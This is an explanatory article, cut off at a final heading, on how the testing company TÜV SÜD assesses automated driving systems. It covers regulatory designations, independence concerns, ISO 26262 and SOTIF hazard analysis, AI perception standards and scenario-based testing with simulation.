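# How TÜV SÜD assesses automated and autonomous driving systems

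## What TÜV SÜD may assess and who makes the decision

TÜV SÜD is a testing, inspection and certification company based in Munich. It began in 1866 as an association for inspecting steam boilers. It now has around 30,000 employees in about 50 countries, according to *We are ready to perform homologation of autonomous vehicles*, its press release about self-driving trucks. Its work includes examining automated driving systems, the sensors, computers and software that steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle in place of a person. Its engineers read the manufacturer's safety documents, audit the processes behind them, run or watch tests, and write a report. A public authority, not TÜV SÜD, decides whether the vehicle may go on the road. In Germany, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, is responsible for vehicles and their systems.

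Engineers and lawmakers classify driving systems on a scale from the standards body SAE International. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, where the system drives anywhere and in any conditions. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed. A Level 2 system does both, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the system drives under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system drives within defined conditions or a defined area and doesn't need a driver to take over.

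A system's level of automation determines which rules apply. Jonas Herde, an officially authorised expert at TÜV SÜD, presented the rules for each level at a talk in Britain in September 2025, using the company's slides *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2025). Level 2 systems fall under United Nations regulations R79 and R171, and Level 3 systems under UN R157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. For Level 4 there are two sets of rules. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers the type approval of fully automated driving systems across the EU. The AFGBV, a German ordinance, covers the approval and operation of vehicles under the country's 2021 Level 4 law, which allows driverless vehicles in approved areas.

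Type approval is an authority's decision that a vehicle type or system meets the rules, so that the manufacturer may produce and sell it. The KBA is the only type-approval authority in Germany. Its *Questions and answers* explains that one type approval covers any number of identical products, whereas an individual approval covers one particular vehicle. The KBA relies on technical services for most of the testing. These are testing bodies that an approval authority has designated to examine vehicles and write the reports on which it bases its decisions. The KBA considers only reports from bodies it has designated itself, and only for the test procedures named in the designation. Once an application is complete and free of errors, the KBA aims to grant an ordinary type approval in 14 calendar days on average, which is possible only because the technical service has already done most of the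 examining.

Regulation (EU) 2018/858 (EUR-Lex, 2024, consolidated version) is the framework law and divides the work of technical services into four categories. A category A service runs tests in its own facilities, and a category B service supervises tests at the manufacturer's site or a third party's. Category C covers the manufacturer's procedures for making sure that every vehicle produced matches the approved type, and category D covers the tests and inspections that check whether it does. A technical service that finds a breach of the rules must report it to the authority, and the authority must refuse the approval if the manufacturer does not correct the breach. A favourable report does not bind the KBA, which may still ask for more or refuse.

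### The designations

The KBA first designated TÜV SÜD for two subjects that apply to all new vehicles, automated or not. TÜV SÜD (2021) announced on 21 June 2021 that it had passed the KBA's audits for UN R155, on cybersecurity, and UN R156, on software updates. R155 requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for protecting its vehicles against attack throughout their life. TÜV SÜD audits those processes. It also assesses the vehicle's security architecture from the manufacturer's documents, such as the results of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the vehicle's systems, and it can run further tests itself. Under R156, it examines the manufacturer's processes for software updates, including over-the-air updates.

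None of that entitles the company to judge how a car drives, but UN R157 does for Level 3. The 2021 release describes R157 without announcing a designation for it, but by early 2023 TÜV SÜD listed it among the designations it held. Herde summarizes the first version of the regulation as a "traffic jam pilot" with fixed conditions and prescribed situations in which the driver takes over. A second version widened the scope.

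The extension to Level 4 came in 2023. *German Federal Motor Authority (KBA) turns to TÜV SÜD for autonomous driving* (James, 2023), a trade magazine article of 30 March, reported it mostly in the words of TÜV SÜD's own release, *Autonomous driving*. Under both Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 and the AFGBV, TÜV SÜD may now also assess the manufacturer's safety management system (its organised processes for keeping a driving system safe from development through use) and the vehicle's safety concept. It may also assess the driving system as a whole and prepare the expert reports for the KBA.

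The release describes the AFGBV as covering vehicles in defined "operational design domains", which conflates two terms that are distinct in German law. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design a system. Herde's example is urban traffic in central Europe, with its climate, roads and surroundings. The law instead uses an operating area, the specific public roads on which the authorities allow a vehicle to run, and Herde's example is a single route. A system can be suited to its ODD and still lack permission to drive on a given street.

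TÜV SÜD also describes its reports as the basis for KBA approval, which slightly overstates their legal role in the German approval route. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) makes the KBA responsible for examining the driving function, the operating manual and the functional safety concept. The KBA may delegate these checks to an officially recognised expert, a technical service with powers for whole vehicles of the class in question, or another body. The KBA can therefore use a TÜV SÜD report to carry out its examination, but the ordinance does not require it to do so.

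The releases of 2021 and 2023 give TÜV SÜD's own account of its designations. The KBA keeps the official record in directories of technical services, with separate editions for whole vehicles, EU rules and UN regulations. Its download page carries editions from March and April 2024. Anyone relying on a designation today should look for a newer record, because a designation under the EU regulation lasts five years at most. Any designation TÜV SÜD held in June 2021 therefore came up for renewal by June 2026. KBA's *Designation* (2026), issued in July 2026 to GTÜ, another German testing company, shows what a renewed certificate looks like. It runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2031 and leaves the list of test procedures to an annex. Herde was still speaking for TÜV SÜD as a technical service in September 2025, but what TÜV SÜD may assess today depends on the annex to its current certificate.

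TÜV Rheinland, a separate company despite the shared name, has announced its own KBA designation for R155, R156 and R157.

### Statutory reports, voluntary certificates and research

A headline about TÜV SÜD assessing a driving system can refer to quite different things. It may mean a statutory report, which TÜV SÜD writes as a technical service under a named regulation for an authority deciding an application.

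An assessment by TÜV SÜD may also be a voluntary certification or inspection. For example, a supplier of a braking controller can ask TÜV SÜD to confirm that its development process or product meets a safety standard, because its customers want that confirmation. TÜV SÜD needs accreditation for this work, which is a confirmation of competence from the national accreditation body. DAkkS's *Anlage zur Akkreditierungsurkunde D-IS-11254-02-00* (2022) accredits TÜV SÜD Auto Service GmbH, the subsidiary Herde works for, to inspect functional safety, which concerns hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems. The scope covers safety management, hardware and software components, production, concept studies and prototypes, so an inspection can happen long before there is a vehicle to approve. A manufacturer may later use the result as evidence, but it is not an approval. Accreditation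 alone also does not make TÜV SÜD a technical service, because the KBA does not consider it sufficient for designation.

Finally, TÜV SÜD can take part in research. It was one of twelve partners in ATLAS-L4, a publicly funded project on driverless trucks for motorway traffic between logistics centres, along with the truck maker MAN and the suppliers Bosch and Knorr-Bremse. The project produced a safety concept. The press release about it is titled "We are ready to perform homologation of autonomous vehicles" (homologation is the industry term for getting a vehicle approved), but no truck received an approval through the project.

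### Who commissions and who pays

The manufacturer usually hires and pays the technical service. In its releases on the designations, TÜV SÜD calls manufacturers its customers and describes the work as part of its "service portfolio". The manufacturer also applies to the KBA and pays the authority's fees, which follow a public scale. Several companies hold designations, so technical services negotiate contracts knowing that a manufacturer can hire another one.

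The AFGBV allows other arrangements. When the KBA passes its examination of a Level 4 vehicle to a technical service, the KBA is the one that gives the order. The same can happen again at the next stage, when the vehicle's registered keeper asks the state authority to approve an operating area. That authority may commission a technical service to judge whether the roads suit the vehicle, or it may require the keeper to supply further expert reports at the keeper's own expense. In one place the technical services have no part at all: Herde complained that applications for test permits under the ordinance go ahead without an assessment by them. (He has an interest here, of course, since an assessment is what his employer sells.)

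### Is the assessor independent?

The European rules on this became stricter in 2018. According to European Accreditation, the association of accreditation bodies, the European Commission saw the need to deal with non-compliant vehicles even before the diesel emissions scandal of September 2015, and it proposed the new regulation to make vehicle testing more independent and reliable.

Under Article 69 of that regulation, a technical service must be a third party with no role in the design, manufacture, supply or maintenance of the vehicle or system it assesses. Its top management and responsible staff may not represent companies that do those things. It must be free from pressures and inducements, "particularly financial", that might influence its judgment. The article does not forbid the manufacturer from paying a fee, but the fee must not influence the result, which is much harder for an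 outsider to check than a ban on fees would be.

Authorities do most of the checking. Before designating a technical service, the authority or the national accreditation body inspects its premises. If the authority does this itself, representatives of at least two other member states and of the Commission take part. The authority must repeat the assessment at least every 30 months, and it may send someone to watch the service during approval tests. The Commission must investigate concerns about a service's competence, and it can restrict or withdraw a designation if the member state fails to act. The KBA also has its own rules. An old edition, *Rules for designation/recognition of test laboratories* (2010), allowed it to suspend a body whose methods raised "qualified doubts" about its impartiality, and ended the designation if the body, or the organisation it belonged to, became a vehicle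 manufacturer.

The doubt about TÜV SÜD's independence concerns advice to carmakers, since it does not build cars itself. Herde said in his talk that a technical service may take on only activities that do not conflict with its official ones, and "this means that we cannot offer consultancy". But in the release on ATLAS-L4, Emmeram Klotz, the head of testing in the company's homologation business, says it is "ready to support manufacturers throughout their work from the earliest development phase". In the 2023 release, Christian Gnandt, then vice president for automated driving, tells manufacturers that they can rely on TÜV SÜD in development as well as approval, and that the company is "contributing significantly to fast market success". An assessor that has helped a customer since early development, and that advertises speed to market, will find it awkward to fail the finished product.

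Herde's slides contain most of the company's answer. He writes that TÜV SÜD can give support "on the basis of the existing legal framework", and lists homologation services, regulatory research, help with testing and communication with authorities. On this view, TÜV SÜD may tell a manufacturer what the rules demand, but telling it how to build the system would be consultancy. Klotz warns that cobblestones, toll barriers and tunnels each bring requirements with them, and that a truck whose developers forgot about tunnels will stop at the entrance to one. An engineer who points out that a route has a tunnel, and that the system must therefore cope with tunnels, is explaining a requirement, which is permitted. Suggesting how the sensors should handle the sudden darkness would be design work, though a discussion could easily move from one to the other.

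"Communication with authorities" is the hardest item on Herde's list to reconcile with Article 69. A technical service's job includes sending reports to the KBA and answering its questions, but arguing the manufacturer's case there would come close to representing the manufacturer, which the article forbids. The slides do not distinguish between these two activities.

Support of this kind is common in the industry. SGS, a competitor, advertises "Consultation and Support" alongside its designations, including help with preparing the manufacturer's documents. The TÜV association's August 2026 entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026) lists consultancy (*Beratung*) among its members' "independent and neutral" services. The entry covers every field in which the members work, and it doesn't show that any of them advises a manufacturer whose vehicle it also assesses. But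 it does suggest that the industry sees less of a conflict between advising and testing than Herde's sentence implies.

Joint development raises a harder problem. TÜV SÜD took part in ATLAS-L4 as a testing body, and its release calls it the only independent and impartial testing company in the project. In the same release, Klotz says "we have developed systems and a safety concept" and expects the results to form the basis for future standards. TÜV SÜD also helped to write the international standards on cybersecurity and software updates that it draws on in its R155 and R156 work. Article 69, however, concerns the particular vehicle or system under assessment, and a research concept is neither. Taking part also has a practical justification, since somebody has to work out how to test driverless trucks, and an assessor new to the technology would do the job poorly. Both arguments seem right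 as far as they go, but they would be weaker if one of the partners built a truck on the ATLAS-L4 concept and hired TÜV SÜD to assess it. TÜV SÜD would then be judging a concept that its own head of testing counts partly as its work. A rule that nobody who supported a development may sign the report on it would largely meet this objection, but neither the releases nor Herde's slides mention one.

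The remaining safeguard is the KBA, which can watch the tests, demand more documents and refuse approval. For a national Level 4 approval, it can also do the examination itself. Its effectiveness as a safeguard depends on whether its staff know enough to disagree with the report. Herde listed the authorities' "need to build up a knowledge base" among the field's practical problems in 2025.

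## Reviewing the safety concept under ISO 26262 and SOTIF

The technical service begins with the manufacturer's documents. For a Level 4 system, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 divides them into three parts. The manufacturer sends the authority a brief information document with its application, and a formal package that describes the system and its safety concept. The manufacturer may keep the third part, the detailed safety analysis, in its own offices because it contains trade secrets, but must let the assessors inspect it there.

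Assessors read these documents with two standards in mind. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns faults such as a failed sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a fault. Neither standard is itself law. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, describes ISO 26262 as best practice that carmakers follow without a direct legal obligation, and notes that UN R157 refers to it. The EU regulation brings in both standards by requiring assessors to be competent in them, so a manufacturer that prefers another method would have to persuade people trained in these two.

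### Describing the system and rating its hazards

Work under ISO 26262 starts with an item definition, which describes the system's functions, limits and connections to the rest of the vehicle. For a driving system, the definition should also include the ODD. The regulation requires the manufacturer to state the maximum speed, road types, countries and weather, and to list everything the system senses and controls. The manufacturer also has to explain what the system does as it approaches the edge of its ODD.

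Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later. Suppose the ODD is defined as "motorways up to 130 km/h" and mentions neither tunnels nor toll barriers, two of the details that TÜV SÜD warns developers about. The hazard analysis may then omit both. Testing may also miss the gap, because the regulation lists toll stations among its road tests but leaves out scenarios outside the ODD. A manufacturer can exclude tunnels on purpose, but the vehicle must then recognise them in time and deal with them safely. An assessor can find such gaps by comparing the ODD with real roads and asking how the vehicle will detect each exclusion.

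In the hazard analysis, engineers list the ways the system could misbehave and rate each one in a particular driving situation. Severity (S) is how badly people could be harmed, exposure (E) is how often the situation occurs, and controllability (C) is how likely the driver or others are to prevent the harm.

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of drivers can prevent harm |
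| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1–10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Over 10% of driving time, or almost every drive | – |

Together the three classes give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. The standard has a table, but adding the class numbers gives the same result: a sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

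If a fault suppresses the braking command as a car approaches the back of a motorway traffic jam, the resulting collision can be fast enough to kill, so the severity is S3. A system meant for busy motorways encounters slowing traffic on almost every drive, so the exposure is E4. At Level 3 the driver may be reading, and the fault may well suppress the request to take over too, so the controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D.

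The rating changes when a driver supervises the system, as at Level 2. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a talk Steininger (2019) gave as a team leader at TÜV SÜD, uses a similar scene: a car travels at 100 km/h in the rain, 200 metres from a jam moving at 30 km/h. The gap closes at about 19 metres per second, and hard braking at 6 m/s² uses up some 30 metres. A driver who is watching therefore has more than eight seconds to notice that the car isn't slowing down and to brake. Most would manage it, but some would not because supervising is dull, so C2 is a reasonable rating. That gives a total of 9, or ASIL C. The requirement is stricter without a supervising driver only because nobody is watching the road, since the fault and the traffic are the same. The target for dangerous random hardware failures then tightens from fewer than one in 10 million hours to fewer than one in 100 million.

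These ratings are judgements, and a manufacturer has a reason to set them a little low. The assessor has to decide whether to rate exposure by duration or by frequency. Frequency seems better for a hazard that arises each time the car meets a traffic jam. Using duration, someone could argue that the ends of jams take up only a few percent of driving time, which would make the exposure E3 and bring even the Level 3 system down to ASIL C.

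Engineers then formulate a safety goal for the hazard, such as "the vehicle shall brake in time for stationary or slow traffic ahead". The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, and the requirements derived from the goal inherit it in turn.

### Checking the architecture and the evidence

When a Level 2 system detects a fault, it can warn the driver and switch itself off, which engineers call fail-safe design. A Level 3 system has to keep control until the driver takes over, and a Level 4 system until the vehicle has come to a safe stop, which they call fail-operational design. Steininger expected the change to fail-operational design to affect the brakes, steering and powertrain as well as the driving computer.

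The regulation's examples of design provisions include falling back on part of the system, switching to a separate backup, using a different kind of system for the same function, and removing the automated function. The manufacturer must explain what triggers the switch to a backup and what the backup cannot do. Assessors also need to look for shared weaknesses, since two brake computers on one power supply will both fail if the supply fails.

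ISO 26262 allows engineers to split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, for instance with an ASIL B requirement on each. Steininger described another arrangement, in which a monitoring channel with a high integrity rating works alongside a complex driving channel with a low rating or none. This only helps if the monitor can detect the jam independently, because two channels that rely on the same camera can both miss it.

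The safety analysis has to work both down from hazards to their possible causes, as a fault tree does, and up from components to possible hazards, as a failure mode and effects analysis does. The assessors spot-check the analysis to see whether the argument is logical and whether the system contains the measures described. The technical service also carries out or witnesses tests in which engineers feed false signals into individual units to imitate a failure, and compares the vehicle's reaction with the documents.

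Evidence of this kind is of little use unless it is linked to the claim it supports. Steininger wrote that results become evidence when they "can be traced back to the achievement of a goal". For example, a manufacturer's report of a million simulated kilometres without a collision would not support the braking goal if nobody could tell which software version ran, or how many of those kilometres ended at a traffic jam. The regulation therefore requires the technical service to record the version of every document it inspected.

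A traceable result can still support the wrong requirement. For example, a system can pass every test of "brake for cars" and still hit a motorcycle. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2020) lists four things to check: whether a requirement matches what its writers meant, whether the requirements cover every safety goal, whether they contradict one another, and whether each is useful.

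Finally, the manufacturer has to show that the system won't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so a good record on empty motorways can't make up for a poor one with cyclists. In 2019, Steininger made a similar distinction, treating development under ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard as a necessary condition for sufficient safety and a positive risk balance compared with human drivers as the sufficient condition.

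### Hazards when nothing is broken

ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe, so only a departure from it can be dangerous. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published ISO 21448 for cases where this assumption is false. The standard defines a functional insufficiency as a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. A triggering condition is the circumstance in a scenario that causes the insufficiency to produce dangerous behaviour. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system brakes on the highway because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. Its perception is not accurate enough, even though no part has failed.

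The standard divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, developers have to remedy the hazard or prove that the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder because nobody can write a test for a situation they haven't thought of. Developers have to search for them with analysis, varied simulations and long drives, then estimate how much risk remains. Harmless scenarios matter less, but identifying them still reduces the number of unknown scenarios.

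For example, a system on a test drive might detect the end of a traffic jam much later than usual, although every component passes its diagnostics. The engineers replay the recording and find that glare from low sun washed out the contrast around the stationary cars. The low sun is the triggering condition, and the limited range of brightness the camera can capture is a performance insufficiency. There may also be an insufficiency of specification if nobody specified how much glare the system had to handle. The scenario has moved from unknown to known, but it is still hazardous.

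ISO lists several kinds of remedy. The developers can modify the system, for example by adding a radar, which sunlight doesn't affect. They can restrict the function, so that the car slows down or won't drive itself into low sun. A Level 3 system can hand over to the driver, but that works poorly when glare appears suddenly after a bend. The remedy also needs analysis, because a radar that reacts to stationary cars may react to bridges as well, and needless braking on a motorway is dangerous too.

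The team then needs an acceptance criterion, which is the risk it will tolerate, and a validation target, which is the result that would show the criterion is met. For example, the criterion might be at most one missed traffic jam in 10 million kilometres driven into low sun. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no miss in *N* kilometres would be e^(−*N*/10,000,000), which falls to 5% at about 30 million kilometres. For 95% confidence, the target would therefore be about 30 million kilometres without a miss. Few manufacturers could drive that far into low sun before launch, which is one reason they use simulation and selected scenarios. After launch, they have to keep watching for SOTIF problems in the field.

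### Learned perception and ISO/PAS 8800

Most modern cameras of this kind feed a neural network that learns to recognise cars and pedestrians from examples. ISO 26262 suits such software poorly. An engineer can review a braking routine line by line against its requirement, but no line in a network defines a pedestrian, and nobody can fully specify what every pedestrian looks like. The network can miss a pedestrian even when the code has no bugs and the computer has no faults. Testing is also less conclusive than usual. Neurohr and colleagues point out that small changes in the input can make learned classifiers err, so a pass in one scene doesn't guarantee a pass in a nearly identical one.

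SOTIF fits neural networks better than ISO 26262 does because it concerns how the system behaves in its surroundings, whatever the cause of the error. It offers less help with the data used to train the network. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It sets no detailed limits for an acceptable network, on the grounds that applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Developers have to build an assurance argument for their own project, with evidence that the AI part is safe enough.

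ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a separate life cycle for data, from safety analysis and requirements through design, collection, verification and validation to maintenance. In the low-sun case, the developers would ask whether missing images could cause a hazard, specify how many scenes with glare they need, and check that the finished dataset contains them. They would also have to ask whether those scenes resemble the roads where the car will drive. The document also covers principles for training and evaluating models, and confidence in software tools. An August 2024 ISO draft adds optional measures, including training for robustness, estimating a model's uncertainty, and handling inputs unlike the training data. The published scope excludes the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so the assessor still has a lot to judge.

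TÜV SÜD lists functional safety and SOTIF among its areas of expertise, but no ISO/PAS 8800 service or certificate from the company appears to be public. Two competitors have announced ISO/PAS 8800 certificates. SGS's *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification* (2025) reports that SGS-TÜV Saar, a separate company from TÜV SÜD, certified the Chinese carmaker's AI safety process. TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified the management processes of Dongfeng's research centre. Both certificates cover an organisation's processes and do not show that a particular network recognises pedestrians.

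### Auditing the safety management system

The last part of the review concerns the manufacturer. The regulation requires documented processes for development, testing, tracking failures and releasing software, along with communication channels between the safety and cybersecurity departments. The manufacturer must also collect data on incidents once vehicles are in use and run its own regular independent audits. An auditor could follow the low-sun problem through these processes, from the first report to the decision to release a fix, and check whether anyone could have marked it closed without solving it.

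The authority issues a certificate of compliance, valid for at most three years, which the manufacturer needs to get approval for the driving system. In UNECE's *UN R157* (2026), a May 2026 proposal, Germany and the UK suggested a similar three-year check for Level 3 systems. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) extended the EU requirement for manufacturers to have arrangements with their suppliers. They now need arrangements with any organisation that helps to develop, make or deploy the driving system, including service providers.

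TÜV SÜD spent a year reviewing Mobileye, which develops driving systems for carmakers, across several sites. In March 2026, it recommended the company's safety management system for Level 4 (Mobileye, 2026). Mobileye writes in the headline of its post that TÜV SÜD "certifies" its safety approach, but the text describes a recommendation for an audit report, which indicates conformity with the EU requirements. This is not the authority's certificate or a vehicle approval.

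### What component certificates cover

TÜV SÜD's certificates for Nvidia, which supplies driving computers and their software, are narrower still. Burke's *Safe Travels*, an Nvidia announcement, reported that TÜV SÜD had certified version 5.2 of the company's operating system, DRIVE OS, to ASIL B. Sources disagree on whether version 6.0 has been certified. Nvidia's own page states that it conforms with ASIL D "upon certification release", meaning the certificate was still to come. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion Platform Achieves Critical Automotive Safety and Cybersecurity Milestones* (2025), a copy of a January 2025 release, also calls the certification pending. An undated, unofficial copy of Nvidia's safety page, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists it as complete. The certificate TÜV SÜD had definitely granted by January 2025 was for Nvidia's cybersecurity engineering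 processes under ISO 21434, and it has no bearing on how well a car drives.

According to the forum announcement *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262*, TÜV SÜD found that Nvidia's Orin chip met ASIL D for systematic faults, such as design errors, but ASIL B for random hardware faults. It assessed the chip as a "safety element out of context", a part designed around assumed uses rather than for a particular vehicle. A carmaker that builds an ASIL D braking function on the chip has to check that those assumptions hold in its vehicle and meet ASIL D for random faults by other means, such as a second computer.

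None of these certificates covers the camera network or the decision to brake. If glare hides the end of the jam, the car will drive on even if the chip and operating system process the image without error. A manufacturer that relies on its suppliers' certificates to show that a vehicle is safe has not addressed how the parts interact or any of SOTIF.

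## Choosing test scenarios and checking the simulation

Fatal accidents are so rare that counting them in test drives is an impractical way to show that a driving system is safe. Steininger explained this in his 2019 talk on PEGASUS, a publicly funded German project that began in 2016. Five carmakers and twelve other partners, with TÜV SÜD as the test laboratory, worked out how to assess a Level 3 system for motorways. Steininger put the average distance between two fatal motorway accidents at 614 million kilometres. By his figures, showing with 95% confidence that a system has half the risk of human drivers would take 6.14 billion test kilometres, or 70 years for a hundred cars driving at 100 km/h day and night.

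His slides don't show how he derived the number, and the simplest calculation gives a smaller one. Fatal accidents are rare and mostly independent of one another, so their number over a given distance roughly follows a Poisson distribution. Half the human risk means one fatal accident per 1.228 billion km. By the same calculation as for missed traffic jams in low sun, a fleet would have to drive about 3.7 billion km without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than that.

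However, a system with exactly half the human risk would average three fatal accidents over 3.7 billion km, and would have only a 1 in 20 chance of having none. The larger figure, 6.14 billion km, probably allows for some accidents. Human drivers would average ten fatal accidents over that distance, since it is ten times 614 million km, and a system with half the risk would average five. If the fleet did have five, the 95% upper limit for its true average would be 10.5, close to the human average of ten. So 6.14 billion km is roughly the distance needed to show that a system twice as safe as human drivers is safer than them at all (strictly, it takes about 6.5 billion). Showing that its risk is no more than half theirs, again with five accidents, would take almost 13 billion km.

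None of these distances is feasible before launch, and a major software change could mean starting again.

### From one traffic jam to ten billion cases

PEGASUS instead tests selected traffic situations, which engineers call scenarios. A scenario typically lasts around ten seconds, according to *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020). This approach leaves out hours of driving on an empty, straight motorway because they reveal little.

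Engineers describe a scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. In Steininger's example, a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway approaches a slow-moving traffic jam in a bend, in summer rain, with a speed limit of 100 km/h. A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, and a concrete scenario fixes one value for each.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
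|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 2–4 m | 3 m |
| Curve radius | 0.6–0.9 km | 0.7 km |
| Position of the traffic sign | 0–200 m | 150 m |
| End of the traffic jam | 10–200 m | 40 m |
| Speed of the traffic jam | 0–30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Distance of the test car | 50–300 m | 200 m |
| Speed of the test car | 80–130 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Temperature | 10–40 °C | 20 °C |
| Droplet size | 20–100 µm | 30 µm |
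| Rainfall | 0.1–10 mm/h | 2 mm/h |

With only ten values for each of the ten parameters, this one logical scenario produces 10 billion concrete ones. At ten seconds each, they add up to about 3,200 years of driving.

Some of these cases are also impossible to pass. A car doing 130 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 109 metres to stop, so it can't stop for stationary traffic 50 metres ahead. Test engineers therefore need a rule for accidents that nobody could have prevented. Büker, Teige and Brockmeyer (2025) describe one in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*. Their software company, BTC Embedded Systems, took it from the EU regulation and UN R157 for the truck project ATLAS-L4. Under this rule, the system needn't prevent an accident that a capable and attentive human driver couldn't prevent. An assessor should still ask why the car was doing 130 km/h if it could see only 50 metres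 ahead.

Testing fewer values saves time, but Neurohr and colleagues warn that a dangerous combination can lie between two tested values. They also warn that a very fine grid produces many redundant tests. Engineers can also draw values according to how often they occur in real traffic. This makes the scenes more realistic but can leave out the rare combinations that cause accidents.

A search algorithm uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one. It needs a measure of danger, such as time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the concrete scenario above, the time to collision is roughly ten seconds. If a slightly wetter road or a slightly higher speed shortens this time, the algorithm next tries an even wetter road or a higher speed. The method works best when small changes in a scene have small effects, which engineers can't assume for perception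 systems trained by machine learning.

Riedmaier and colleagues distinguish testing, which checks a finite set of concrete scenarios, from falsification, which looks for a single scenario where the system breaks a safety requirement. Neither proves anything about untested scenarios. Formal verification would prove mathematically that the system meets its requirements throughout its ODD, but it doesn't yet scale to complex systems. Riedmaier and colleagues recommend combining formal verification with scenario tests.

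PEGASUS uses three kinds of test. Engineers run all the logical scenarios in simulation, where software varies the parameters and checks for safety violations. They then run the critical cases and selected standard tests on a proving ground with the complete vehicle. Remote-controlled or automated cars and soft crash targets stand in for other traffic. Road drives follow guidelines on route, weather and time of day but have no fixed scenarios, because they are meant to find surprises. Engineers add these surprises to the scenario database and replay them in simulation.

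### The hidden cyclist

The PEGASUS project covered motorways, and its successor, VVM, covered cities and Levels 4 and 5. In VVM, TÜV SÜD studied a scenario in which a parked truck hides a cyclist from an approaching car. The company's press release *Autonomous driving in urban environments* describes the study, which used the open-source simulator openPASS. An algorithm randomly varied the positions and speeds of the car and bicycle, and the position and size of the parked vehicle, in small steps. For example, it moved the car half a metre towards the junction and the cyclist 20 centimetres.

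The scene was harmless when the car could detect the cyclist in time. It became more critical as the parked vehicle got "bigger" and blocked more of the line of sight. Suppose the car is driving at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 23 metres to stop. It can stop if the cyclist comes into view 30 metres ahead. A larger parked vehicle can reduce that distance to 20 metres, which is too short, even if neither the car nor the cyclist changes speed.

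The two step sizes are the only numerical results or settings the company published. The release has no collision rate, no threshold at which the scene becomes critical and no count of simulations, so it illustrates the method without showing how well it works. TÜV SÜD also managed openPASS as a product and wanted authorities to accept simulation as a test method for approvals. If a manufacturer submits results from openPASS, TÜV SÜD may have to assess a tool it helped to run. By the end of VVM, its 21 partners had agreed on a set of methods and a way of arguing that a system is safe in urban traffic, according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

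### Test cases for one particular vehicle

With a fixed list of scenarios, all vehicles face the same tests, although one may have a blind spot where another has a radar. TÜV SÜD supported research on this problem at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). It funded the survey by Riedmaier and colleagues, which a TÜV SÜD employee co-wrote, and Ponn's doctoral research, reported in *How to Define System-Specific Corner Cases for the Type Approval* (2021).

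Ponn wanted to help technical services find the most difficult test cases for the specific vehicle they are assessing. He combined three methods. The first analyses where the sensors are weak, the second characterises how the vehicle drives, and the third scores the complexity of a traffic situation from several weighted factors. He reasoned that a system is more likely to fail in a difficult scene. An earlier study gives this some support, as it found that a lane departure warning system failed more often in complex situations.

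Ponn, Lanz and Diermeyer (2020), in *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, developed the sensor analysis further, also with TÜV SÜD's money. They start with a three-dimensional grid around the vehicle. For each point, a simplified sensor model gives the probability *P* of detecting another vehicle there in given environmental conditions. An algorithm then looks for the path on which another vehicle could get close while remaining hard to detect. The cost of each step of length *d* is

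*J* = *d* × (*k* + *P*) / (*k* + 1)

where *k* sets how much the length of the path matters. With *k* = 0.1, a metre in full view costs 1 and a metre in a blind spot costs 0.09, so the algorithm will accept a path up to 11 times as long to stay hidden. With *k* = 1, it will accept one only twice as long. Finally, the researchers convert the path into a motorway, complete with bends, crests and dips, on which a car at 130 km/h catches up with a vehicle at 80 km/h. They exclude roads that break the German design rules, for example because a bend is too tight. In preliminary trials, the path-finding algorithm they chose, A*, was faster and gave better paths than a rival modelled on the behaviour of ants.

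This approach suits a technical service because it doesn't need a simulation model of the complete driving system, which a manufacturer may not want to hand over. But a detection probability for each position describes a camera only crudely. It can represent a gap in coverage or a loss of range in rain, but not a neural network failing to detect a pedestrian because of an unusual coat.

Ponn was writing for future UN rules. The EU regulation of 2022 has since superseded part of this work by setting out both test scenarios and checks on the simulation. Search methods have also advanced. ATLAS-L4 used one that estimates the remaining risk when it finds no failure, but this requires the manufacturer's software.

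### Comparing a simulation with real trucks

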